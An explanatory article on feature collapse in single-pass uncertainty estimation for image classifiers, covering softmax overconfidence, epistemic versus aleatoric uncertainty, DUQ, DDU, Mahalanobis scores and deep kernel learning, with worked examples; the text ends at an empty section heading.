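# Feature collapse in single-pass uncertainty models, and ensembling as a remedy

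## Estimating uncertainty in one pass, and what feature collapse means

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A hospital that uses a classifier to screen scans, or a carmaker that uses one to interpret camera images, also needs to know how far to trust each prediction, so that a doctor or a backup system can take over the doubtful cases. Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that tries to put a number on this trust. Some methods need little computation because they run the network only once and check whether its internal description of the input resembles its descriptions of the training data. Feature collapse occurs when the network gives an unfamiliar input a description like those of the training data, so the input wrongly passes the check.

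*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) divides the usual classifier into two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x). This list, called the feature vector, is the network's internal description of the input. The output layer multiplies h(x) by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. The result, Wh(x) + b, holds one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Training adjusts both parts together.

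### Why high confidence can mislead

Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. People often read the largest probability as the network's confidence. Because the exponential grows so fast, this confidence depends heavily on the scale of the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by five raises that probability to 0.99 without changing the ranking of the classes.

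This matters most for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of an aeroplane. The softmax must divide a total probability of one between "cat" and "dog". An even split would be sensible, but ordinary training doesn't reward it, because the training data contains no aeroplanes.

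Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem is inherent in ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance travelled along the line, so the softmax confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

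The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but the experiments suggest that networks can still be overconfident within those limits. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1. When they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images. The effect was milder but still clear on real pictures. The network's mean confidence was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that belong to none of its ten classes.

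A mean confidence of 0.800 is too high for house numbers, but it is lower than 0.949, and a detector can exploit the difference. The standard measure of how well it does so is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose an uncertainty score gives two OOD images 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar images 0.5 and 0.1. The OOD image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC ignores the absolute size of the scores, so it can be high even when the confidences are absurd. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was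 still 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident on digits. Softmax confidence is therefore a respectable baseline for more elaborate scores to beat, even though it is a poor estimate of probability.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

One problem with softmax outputs is that they don't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8. Nobody can tell the true class from the image, and collecting more digits will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A digit classifier should have high epistemic uncertainty on a photograph of a shoe, and this uncertainty should fall if the classifier is retrained with labelled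 shoes in its training set. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) includes this behaviour in its definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is high at a new point and falls once that point is added to the training data.

OOD detection requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, tracks aleatoric uncertainty well enough on familiar data, since a network tends to divide the probability for an ambiguous 3 between "3" and "8". But Mukhoti and colleagues found that this entropy is close to arbitrary on OOD inputs. Several networks trained on the same data can give the same OOD input low entropy, high entropy or anything in between.

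The two definitions are not firm. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that researchers have used "epistemic" for different quantities, based on variance, information and density. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can change its label when the model or its inputs change. For example, a blurred digit can be irreducibly ambiguous at one camera resolution and clear at a higher one. The rough distinction is enough for the narrower job of flagging aeroplane images given to a cat-and-dog classifier.

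### Several networks or one

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the deep ensemble, a set of networks, five by default, that are trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the examples. The ensemble predicts by averaging its members' class probabilities, and the members' disagreement on an input estimates epistemic uncertainty.

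The method works well, but five members need five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes (runs of an input through a network). A data centre may be able to handle this, but a car that must react to a camera frame within milliseconds, on a computer with limited memory, may not. A single-pass model suits such settings better because it has fixed weights and produces both a prediction and an uncertainty score from one forward pass. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) named this family "deterministic uncertainty methods" in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*.

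Hein and colleagues also proved a more encouraging theorem, based on the same idea as these models. If a classifier computes its logits from distances between the input and the training examples, with an influence that fades as the distance grows, then its probabilities become nearly equal far from all the training data, where it should be uncertain. But distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, because shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values while the cat stays the same. Single-pass models therefore measure distance between feature vectors.

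Two single-pass methods recur in the literature. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from van Amersfoort and colleagues, scores an input by how far its features lie from the nearest class centroid, a vector representing the typical features of one class. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class after training and treats an input as uncertain if its features fall in a sparse area. Both are still current, and *probly* (2026) covers them among its uncertainty methods. Gillis and Trappenberg regard deep ensembles as the gold standard but put DUQ and DDU in the top tier for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, with a fraction of the computation.

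However, the theorem about distance-based classifiers concerns distances between inputs. Its guarantee does not carry over when distances are measured between features instead of pixels, because a feature extractor can map two very different inputs to the same point.

### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues named feature collapse in the DUQ paper, defining it as the mapping of OOD data to in-distribution feature representations, the part of feature space where the training classes sit. Elsewhere in the paper they use the term more broadly, for any case in which a network maps distinct inputs to the same output. The broader sense includes a lot of harmless behaviour, since a classifier should treat two photographs of the same cat alike. Collapse is harmful when one of the inputs is in-distribution and the other is OOD.

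Feature collapse is different from softmax overconfidence, and worse. An overconfident network may still give an aeroplane unusual features, which the output layer turns into a large logit for "dog". A better score can still detect the aeroplane from those features. But if the aeroplane and some ordinary dog have the same feature vector, everything computed from that vector is the same for both, including the logits, the distance to the nearest centroid and the density. No change to the output layer can then separate them. Even without an exact match, a distance score fails if OOD inputs land within the normal scatter of a training class.

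*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates feature collapse with an example that later papers cite. The inputs are points on a plane. Two round clouds of points, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution, form the two classes, and a grid of unrelated points covers the surrounding space. A star marks one grid point well away from both clouds. The researchers trained a network to tell the clouds apart and plotted where its feature extractor sent every point. The extractor had mapped the whole plane onto a single line and placed the star on top of class data, so any score based on distance in that feature space would treat the star as an ordinary member of a class. They then trained a second network, restricted by residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation,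 which rescales a layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch any input. This network kept the points in roughly their original arrangement, and the star remained away from the class data.

Li and colleagues used photographs to produce a result very like this two-dimensional toy example. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped those of the cats. A distance score that allows for the spread of the features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The images themselves may account for some of the overlap, since van Amersfoort and colleagues note that certain CIFAR-10 cats and dogs are indistinguishable at 32 by 32 pixels, but they cannot be the main explanation. The same kind of network, trained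 on all ten classes, classifies about 94% of test images correctly, which it could hardly do if it confused most cats with dogs. So the images usually contain enough information to tell cats from dogs, but the network trained without dogs did not preserve it in its features.

### Other things called collapse

Machine learning has several collapses, and three of them are easy to confuse with this one.

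Neural collapse is the discovery of Papyan and colleagues. They kept training classifiers after the error on the training set had reached zero, and watched the features. The training examples of each class drew together until they nearly coincided with the class average, while the averages themselves moved towards equal lengths and equal angles from one another. The pattern held across seven image datasets and three types of network, and it came with better accuracy on new test images. Neural collapse is thus a statement about training examples within a class. By itself it leaves open where an aeroplane will land: a network could shrink every class to a point and still send aeroplanes somewhere else. (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) has to separate neural collapse from yet another namesake, model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate by training on their own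 output.)

Embedding collapse occurs in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. A common method is to alter each image in two ways, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and train the network to give both versions matching feature vectors, or embeddings. A network can do this perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, but it is then useless because its output doesn't distinguish one image from another. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary but fill only some of the available dimensions. They trained a network with 128-number embeddings and found that the embeddings hardly varied along a number of directions. Geometrically, this resembles the two-cloud picture,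 where a plane became a line. But embedding collapse shows up on ordinary data and wastes capacity, whereas feature collapse can go unnoticed until an OOD input arrives and gets features like those of ordinary data.

Epistemic uncertainty collapse concerns the outputs of many networks, not the features of one. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into sub-ensembles and measured how much the sub-ensembles disagreed with each other about SVHN images. As the sub-ensembles got larger, they disagreed less and OOD detection slowly got worse. This is mostly because averages over many members all approach the same overall average, even when the individual members still differ. Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a single wide network, and found that wider networks disagreed less on digit images. However, detection improved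 slightly in that experiment, so less disagreement does not necessarily worsen the ranking that AUROC measures.

### Three remedies

In *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) discuss three ways to keep the information that feature collapse destroys. The first is to constrain the feature extractor during training so that inputs that start far apart stay apart in feature space. The second is to train an ensemble and detect unfamiliar inputs from the differences between its members, although they warn that all the members may collapse such an input to the same point. The third is to use one network and read its earlier layers, before the later ones lose the difference between inputs.

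## Why training sends different inputs to the same features

A classifier is not trained on OOD inputs, so its training objective does not directly constrain the features they get. But the objective determines which properties of an input the feature extractor responds to. If an OOD input differs from the training data only in properties that the extractor ignores, it will get features similar to those of training inputs.

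### Properties that do not predict the label

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a small example in the DUQ paper. Each input is a pair of numbers, x1 and x2, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x1, except that noise occasionally flips it. No classifier can do better than sign(x1), so the feature map f(x) = x1 discards x2 but keeps everything a classifier needs.

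The input (1, 1000) is unlike the training data, because its second number lies a thousand standard deviations from the mean. But f gives it the feature 1, the same feature it gives the ordinary input (1, 0), so any score computed from f is the same for both.

Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what the two numbers represent. If they are medical measurements, a value of 1000 is alarming and a doctor would want to know. If x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so somebody has to decide which changes in the input should count, and feature collapse is a fault only relative to that decision. Designers already make some of these decisions, such as using convolutional layers because they assume that moving an object across a photograph does not change what it is.

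The example shows that a classifier can drop x2 without increasing its classification loss, but not that training will make it do so. Suppose the feature extractor passes on both numbers and the output layer gives x2 a weight of zero. The predictions, and therefore the loss, are the same, but (1, 1000) now has very unusual features.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, use a linear model to show what tips the balance. The features are z = Ax for some matrix A, the output layer computes a weighted sum of them, and training minimises the classification loss plus weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Copying x2 into the features requires a nonzero entry in A. That entry adds to the penalty and does nothing for the loss, so the best A leaves it out. More generally, if the classes differ along one direction a, the best A responds only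 to movement along a. An OOD input that departs from the training data at right angles to a then gets the same features as if it had not departed at all. (This assumes that the other directions can't help to cancel out noise along a.)

Yang and colleagues list pressures that have the same effect in deep networks, which are not linear. The training signal reaches the feature extractor through the output layer's weights, so with ten classes it can push the features in at most ten independent directions, even if the feature vector has 2,048 entries. Random cropping and recolouring of the training images also teach the network to ignore changes in framing and colour, some of which might have helped identify an unfamiliar image.

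Networks also discard information that matters to the task. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in a handwritten-digit dataset and in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the network's hidden activations. They trace this partly to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which only requires enough evidence to predict the training labels. If shape and texture each identify the object in every training image, a network can fit the labels from texture alone.

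Some information may survive in the features and disappear only in the output layer. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose that small output weights help separate the known classes but suppress features that would reveal an unknown class. They got the best detection by combining the features from before and after multiplying them by the output weights. Losing information in the output layer is not feature collapse in the strict sense, and a score computed directly from the feature vector can avoid it.

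### Compression

Information theory gives a more general version of the same argument. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A representation z of an input x is sufficient for the label y if it retains everything that x reveals about y, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y). *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient representation as a sufficient one with the smallest possible I(z; x). When z is a fixed function of x, a sufficient z is minimal exactly when one can compute it from any other sufficient representation.

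Benkert and colleagues describe training a neural network as a search for a minimal sufficient representation, so they object to forcing the network to preserve distances. In the two-number example, x1 is sufficient but not minimal, because its sign alone carries all the information about the label. The minimal representation is therefore a single bit, which is the same for (1, 0), (1, 1000) and (3, 0). In general, a minimal sufficient representation maps all inputs with the same label probabilities to the same point, so if the labels contain no noise, each class shrinks to one point.

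*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as *Beyond the Class Subspace*, applies this reasoning to datasets in which every image is of one kind, such as X-rays. It splits an input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which identify the kind of image and are independent of the class features. Domain features would help a model trained on X-rays detect a photograph of a cat, but they don't help it tell one disease from another, since every training image is an X-ray. The paper proves that a sufficient representation that minimises a standard compression objective has zero mutual information with the domain features.

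I would be an overstatement to read this as a proof that real networks lose all domain information.

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, not the compression objective, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Mutual information is also an average over the training distribution, so it does not determine what the network does elsewhere. In the two-number example, x2 practically never goes beyond 10 or −10, so the feature map f(x) = x1 + max(0, |x2| − 10) carries no information about x2 on the training data. But it maps the input (1, 1000) to 991.

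The experiments suggest that training on labels removes a lot of information from a network's features. Yang and colleagues took DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a wide variety of pictures, and scored inputs by the distance from their features to the nearest training features. They set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images and counted how many familiar images it wrongly flagged. When the OOD images came from other domains, the network wrongly flagged an average of 0.9% across ten datasets before fine-tuning on each dataset's labels, and 25.4% afterward. When the OOD images came from unseen classes in the same domain, fine-tuning instead reduced false alarms from 79.7% to 61.9%. So fine-tuning seems to have replaced some information about the kind of image with information about classes. The loss was far from total, though, since a score with no information would wrongly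 flag 95% of familiar images.

### When the objective itself rewards collapse

Deep kernel learning adds a pressure toward feature collapse that ordinary classifiers lack. It builds on the Gaussian process, a model that predicts the value at a new point from the values at training points. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between any two points, typically near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. If a new point correlates with none of the training points, the prediction there is uncertain. Deep kernel learning first passes the inputs through a neural network, so the kernel depends on distances between features.

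Training adjusts the network and the kernel together to maximise the log marginal likelihood, which is the log probability of the training targets y under the model:

log p(y) = −½ log |K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

Here K is the table of kernel values for every pair of training points, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. The first term is the complexity penalty and the second measures how well the model fits the data.

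Two training points are enough to show what the penalty does. Suppose each has a variance of 1, the noise is 0.01 and their correlation is ρ. The determinant is 1.01² − ρ², which falls from about 1.02 at ρ = 0 to 0.04 at ρ = 0.99. The first term of the log likelihood therefore rises from about −0.01 to 1.61. Since the network controls the features, it can raise ρ by moving the two points closer together.

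In their paper on deep kernel learning, van Amersfoort and colleagues turn this into an informal proof that the objective rewards collapse without limit. They start from a lemma in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021). If training can also adjust the kernel's overall scale (the signal variance), the data-fit term always equals −N/2 at the optimum, where N is the number of training points. That appears to leave only the complexity penalty to improve. If two inputs get identical features, two rows of K are identical and its determinant is zero. As the noise also shrinks towards zero, the log determinant goes to minus infinity and the likelihood grows without bound. In practice, only the network's limited capacity prevents this.

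Ober and colleagues saw a similar effect in a regression problem with 200 points and one input variable. The data-fit term settled near −100, as the lemma predicts, while the kernel correlated almost all inputs with one another. The fitted curve was jagged and very inaccurate outside the training data. Training on small random batches reduced the problem.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the argument treats the best signal variance as fixed, when it depends on the kernel and the targets. A measure of data fit therefore comes back into the objective through the signal variance. They add that the argument would also apply to simple kernels, which could shrink the determinant by correlating all points over long distances. Gaussian processes with such kernels would then fit nearly straight lines, which they don't do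 in practice.

The two-point case supports part of the original claim. With the noise fixed at one hundredth of the signal variance, and the signal variance set to its best value for each ρ, raising ρ from 0 to 0.99 improves the log likelihood by 2.30 if both targets are 1 and worsens it by 2.30 if they are 1 and −1. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that the objective does not reward correlating everything. But it does reward merging points that share a target, and that reward still grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. A flexible network can merge such points selectively, which a simple kernel with one length scale cannot do.

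This argument covers less than the phrase "feature collapse" suggests. K contains only training points, so the proof shows that training points move together but does not cover OOD inputs. An extractor that squeezes the training data onto a line may well squeeze everything else onto it too, as in the two-cloud picture, but that picture shows only one network. The lemma also assumes regression with Gaussian noise. Its extension to classifiers relies on approximations, and the objective of a standard softmax classifier has no determinant.

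### From neural collapse to feature collapse

In neural collapse, each training class shrinks to a point, the output layer's weights line up with the class averages, and that layer ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest. Unfamiliar inputs might be pulled in as well, but neural collapse describes only the training classes and the output layer, so it doesn't show that they are. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, call neural collapse and feature collapse closely related but distinct.

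Jimenez and Katzfuss nonetheless use neural collapse as a practical warning sign. They divide the within-class variance of a layer's features by the total variance, and treat the layer as collapsed if the ratio is below 0.2. Their example is a network that classifies dogs and cats and is given a picture of a mouse. The mouse's features differ clearly from a cat's in earlier layers, but the difference has vanished by the last layer.

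The ratio is only a proxy, because it is computed without any OOD inputs. Suppose one class has features 0.9 and 1.1 on a line, and the other has −0.9 and −1.1. The variance within classes is 0.01 and the total variance is 1.01, so the ratio is about 0.01, a severe collapse. The ratio would be the same whether an OOD input landed at 1, where it would look like a perfect member of the first class, or at 5, where any distance score would be high.

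What else has to be true for the OOD input to look familiar? *Beyond the Class Subspace* gives the most precise answer. Call the directions in which the training classes differ the class subspace. With C classes it has at most C − 1 dimensions, so ten classes need only nine of a network's 2,048. Let P be the projection onto this subspace. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the features z of an OOD input and the features z′ of a training example splits in two:

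‖z − z′‖² = ‖P(z − z′)‖² + ‖(I − P)(z − z′)‖²

The distance is small only if both parts are small. The OOD input's features must lie near a training class within the class subspace and have almost no component outside it. Neural collapse ensures that training examples have almost no component outside the subspace, but it guarantees neither condition for an OOD input.

Yang and colleagues measured the part of the features outside the subspace on eight datasets, each with a single kind of image. Six datasets showed severe compression, with features varying in roughly as many directions as there were classes. On those six, OOD images still had a larger part outside the subspace than familiar images did in 28 of 30 comparisons. A distance score that accounts for the spread of the features could use some of what lies outside the subspace. When set to catch 95% of images from other domains, this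 score wrongly flagged an average of 25.6% of familiar images across all eight datasets, compared with 51.3% for softmax confidence.

The degree of compression is also a poor guide to how well detection works on a given dataset. Of the eight datasets, a collection of rock photographs was the least compressed, with features varying in about 62 times as many directions as there were classes. Yet in their 2025 experiments, Yang and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour score wrongly flagged 61.8% of familiar rock images as unfamiliar, compared with 13.2% of colon tissue images, whose features were heavily compressed. The rock collection has only about 1,500 training images and the colon collection over 67,000, which may account for much of the difference. Still, a network can evidently avoid neural collapse and remain bad at spotting unfamiliar inputs.

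Other work suggests that the features of OOD inputs often lie away from those of the trained classes. *NECO* (2023) reports that, as training proceeds, the average feature vector of OOD data tends towards a right angle with every class average. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) analyses networks that learn a series of tasks, and defines a class as OOD if its average has no component in the class subspace. Once neural collapse sets in, training no longer updates the part of the features outside that subspace, and weight decay shrinks it at every step. The average of the OOD class therefore drifts to the origin, where no trained class sits. Weight decay thus erases differences among the features of unfamiliar inputs, but does not necessarily move them closer to those of a trained class.

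These results concern averages, which can hide collapse in individual cases. If the features of OOD images fell exactly on the class averages, evenly across the classes, their own average would be at the centre, with no component in the class subspace. The theorem from Lanzillotta and colleagues does not rule this out, because the spread of the OOD features around their average grows with the size of the class averages and need not vanish.

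Evidence from predictions agrees with the evidence from averages. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that, as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often approach a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, that guess would give each class a probability of 10%. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Hein and colleagues that confidence tends to 1 far from the data, but the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while the newer finding is a tendency across the shifts tested in the paper's experiments.

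Deliberately tightening the classes has had mixed effects on OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, an extra penalty that pulls training features towards their class centre, made detection worse. The paper also reports that rescaling every feature vector to the same length improved detection, even though this makes neural collapse happen earlier. Tightness alone therefore cannot determine how well a model detects OOD inputs.

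Similarity to a training class seems to matter more. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a network can separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks by their fur, legs and faces, which dogs have too. A dog therefore lands near the cats within the class subspace, and training did not reward the network for keeping the details that would set it apart. The measurements in *Beyond the Class Subspace* fit this explanation. The distance score wrongly flagged 25.6% of familiar images when the OOD images came from other domains, but 70.1% when they came from unseen classes in the same domain.

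## Scoring an input by its distance to class features

A distance score turns the position of an input's features into a single number. DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, is a good example because it trains the features and the score together and its calculation is short.

### How DUQ works

DUQ keeps the feature extractor of an ordinary classifier and replaces the output layer. Each class c gets its own weight matrix W_c and its own centroid e_c, which is a vector of n numbers. The matrix turns the features f(x) into n numbers too, and a function called a radial-basis kernel compares them with the centroid:

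K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

The kernel value is 1 when W_c f(x) equals the centroid and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate that depends on the length scale σ. DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its certainty. Unlike softmax probabilities, kernel values need not add up to one, so they can all be near zero at once, indicating that the input fits none of the classes.

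Separate matrices let the network use a property for one class and disregard it for another. For example, colour is little help in recognising a car but quite useful for a frog. Van Amersfoort and colleagues expected this to reduce feature collapse by making the extractor less likely to discard properties that matter to only some classes. However, if every W_c discards a property, the score does not depend on it, even when the features still contain it.

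The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, an arrangement known as one-versus-rest. For an input of class y, the loss is

−log K_y − Σ log(1 − K_c), summed over every class c other than y.

The first part pulls the input towards its own centroid, and the sum pushes it away from the others. The logarithm in the first part cancels the kernel's exponential and leaves the squared distance divided by 2nσ². The pull therefore grows with distance, whereas the kernel's slope is almost zero far from the centroid.

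Gradient descent adjusts the feature extractor and the matrices, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a moving average of W_c f(x) over the training images of its class. DUQ keeps a running sum of these vectors and a running count of the images. After each batch, it multiplies both by a number γ, usually between 0.99 and 0.999, adds (1 − γ) times the batch's sum and count, and divides the new sum by the new count. Suppose γ is 0.99, a one-dimensional centroid is at 1, and a batch with the usual number of images averages 2. The centroid then moves to 1.01.

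The loss keeps falling a little as the centroids move apart, so without a constraint they would never settle. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prevent this by penalising large weights. They also add a gradient penalty, which encourages the network to respond to changes in the input.

The basic design is much older than DUQ. Networks that classify by distance to a centroid are called radial-basis-function (RBF) networks. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) traces the deep version to LeNet5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten characters that compared an image's features with a fixed vector for each character. Softmax soon replaced this output layer because it trained faster and was slightly more accurate. Deep RBF networks had unstable centroids and vanishing gradients, which DUQ addresses with its moving average and loss, respectively. On Fashion-MNIST, a set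 of small greyscale pictures of clothing, DUQ without the gradient penalty matched the 92.4% accuracy of a softmax network.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, with centroids (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let both weight matrices be the identity, so W_c f(x) = f(x), and let n = 2 and σ = 0.5. Then 2nσ² = 1, and the kernel value for each class is exp(−d²), where d is the distance from f(x) to that class's centroid.

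| Features | Cat kernel | Dog kernel | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| (3, 3) | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | near 0 |

An input with features (0.9, 0.1) looks like a typical cat, one at (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the classes, and one at (3, 3) resembles neither class. The distance score works as intended for these three inputs.

Now suppose the input is an aeroplane and the feature extractor maps it to (0.9, 0.1). The squared distance to the cat centroid is still 0.02, so the certainty is still 0.98. The score can detect unfamiliar inputs only if their features have not collapsed onto those of familiar ones. You can't tell from the score whether this has happened, because a high score is equally consistent with a real cat and an aeroplane whose features have collapsed. Changing σ after training doesn't help, because it changes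 the scores but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

Two years before the DUQ paper named the problem, Habib Zadeh and colleagues wrote that a network might map inputs it should reject into the accepted part of feature space, though they thought this uncommon. The results for DUQ suggest that it is common enough to matter. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD data, DUQ without its gradient penalty had an AUROC of 0.861, worse than an ordinary softmax network's 0.906. Adding the penalty raised it to 0.927. But with Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, DUQ without the penalty scored 0.948 and the softmax network only 0.843. Measuring distance can therefore work much better or worse than softmax, depending on where the features of the OOD inputs land.

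### Fitting a Gaussian to each class

DUQ needs a special output layer and a special loss. A simpler approach is to train an ordinary softmax classifier, freeze it, and fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class.

The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues applied to deep networks in 2018, uses the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The covariance matrix records how much features vary around their class average in each direction. The score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

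d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where z is the input's feature vector. A large score marks the input as unfamiliar. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for more in a direction where familiar features hardly vary. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, moving 0.5 from the average adds 0.25 to the score along the first axis and 25 along the second. DUQ with identity matrices would treat the two moves alike.

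DDU, from Mukhoti and colleagues, gives each class its own covariance matrix as well as its own average. It weights each Gaussian by the share of training images in that class and adds them up to get a density q(z). A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training set and needs no OOD examples. (A separate matrix per class does need plenty of data. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, but CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class. Each matrix then has directions with no variance at all, and one must add a small constant to its diagonal before inverting it.)

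DDU changes only the score, so its density score can be compared with softmax entropy on the same networks, and density is often but not always better. Mukhoti and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalisation. Replacing softmax entropy with density raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.944 to 0.961. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the same change raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.774 to 0.875, but lowered it from 0.815 to 0.781 against Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of everyday things.

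Lee and colleagues got competitive results from the Mahalanobis score only by perturbing the inputs, combining scores from several layers, and tuning the method on OOD examples. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that these steps were necessary because of feature collapse, since nothing in the method stops the extractor from mapping different inputs to the same features. Fitting Gaussians to the features does not prevent collapse, so DDU adds spectral normalisation and residual connections to discourage it.

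### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Mukhoti and colleagues also criticize DUQ for confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. In the worked example, an animal halfway between cat and dog scores 0.61. An input with features (1.5, −0.5) lies on the side of the cat centroid away from the dogs and also scores 0.61. DUQ's score therefore doesn't distinguish the first input's high aleatoric uncertainty from the second's high epistemic uncertainty.

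The confusion comes partly from the loss. Suppose people label a certain kind of blurred image "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. The one-versus-rest loss is then lowest when both kernel values are 0.5, so DUQ should end up with a certainty of 0.5 on these images no matter how many it trains on. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

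DDU uses two numbers, the density and the softmax entropy. If the density is below a threshold that about 99% of training images exceed, DDU treats the input as OOD and ignores the class probabilities. Otherwise, it uses the entropy to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

The difference matters in active learning, where a model is used to select which images people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool of 1,000 ordinary handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones made by blending pairs of digits. Each model started with 20 labelled images and repeatedly received labels for the five it was most uncertain about. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while a model using softmax entropy never got above about 50%. DUQ also did much worse than DDU, presumably because many of the images it selected were digits with no clear answer.

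But DDU can fail to separate ambiguous images from OOD ones if ambiguous images are rare in training. Two tight Gaussians will then leave a gap between the classes, and an ambiguous image that falls into the gap will have a low density. DDU would call it OOD, much as DUQ would. In their main demonstration on digits, Mukhoti and colleagues avoided this by making half of the training images ambiguous, so the Gaussians could widen to cover them.

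### How to tell whether features have collapsed

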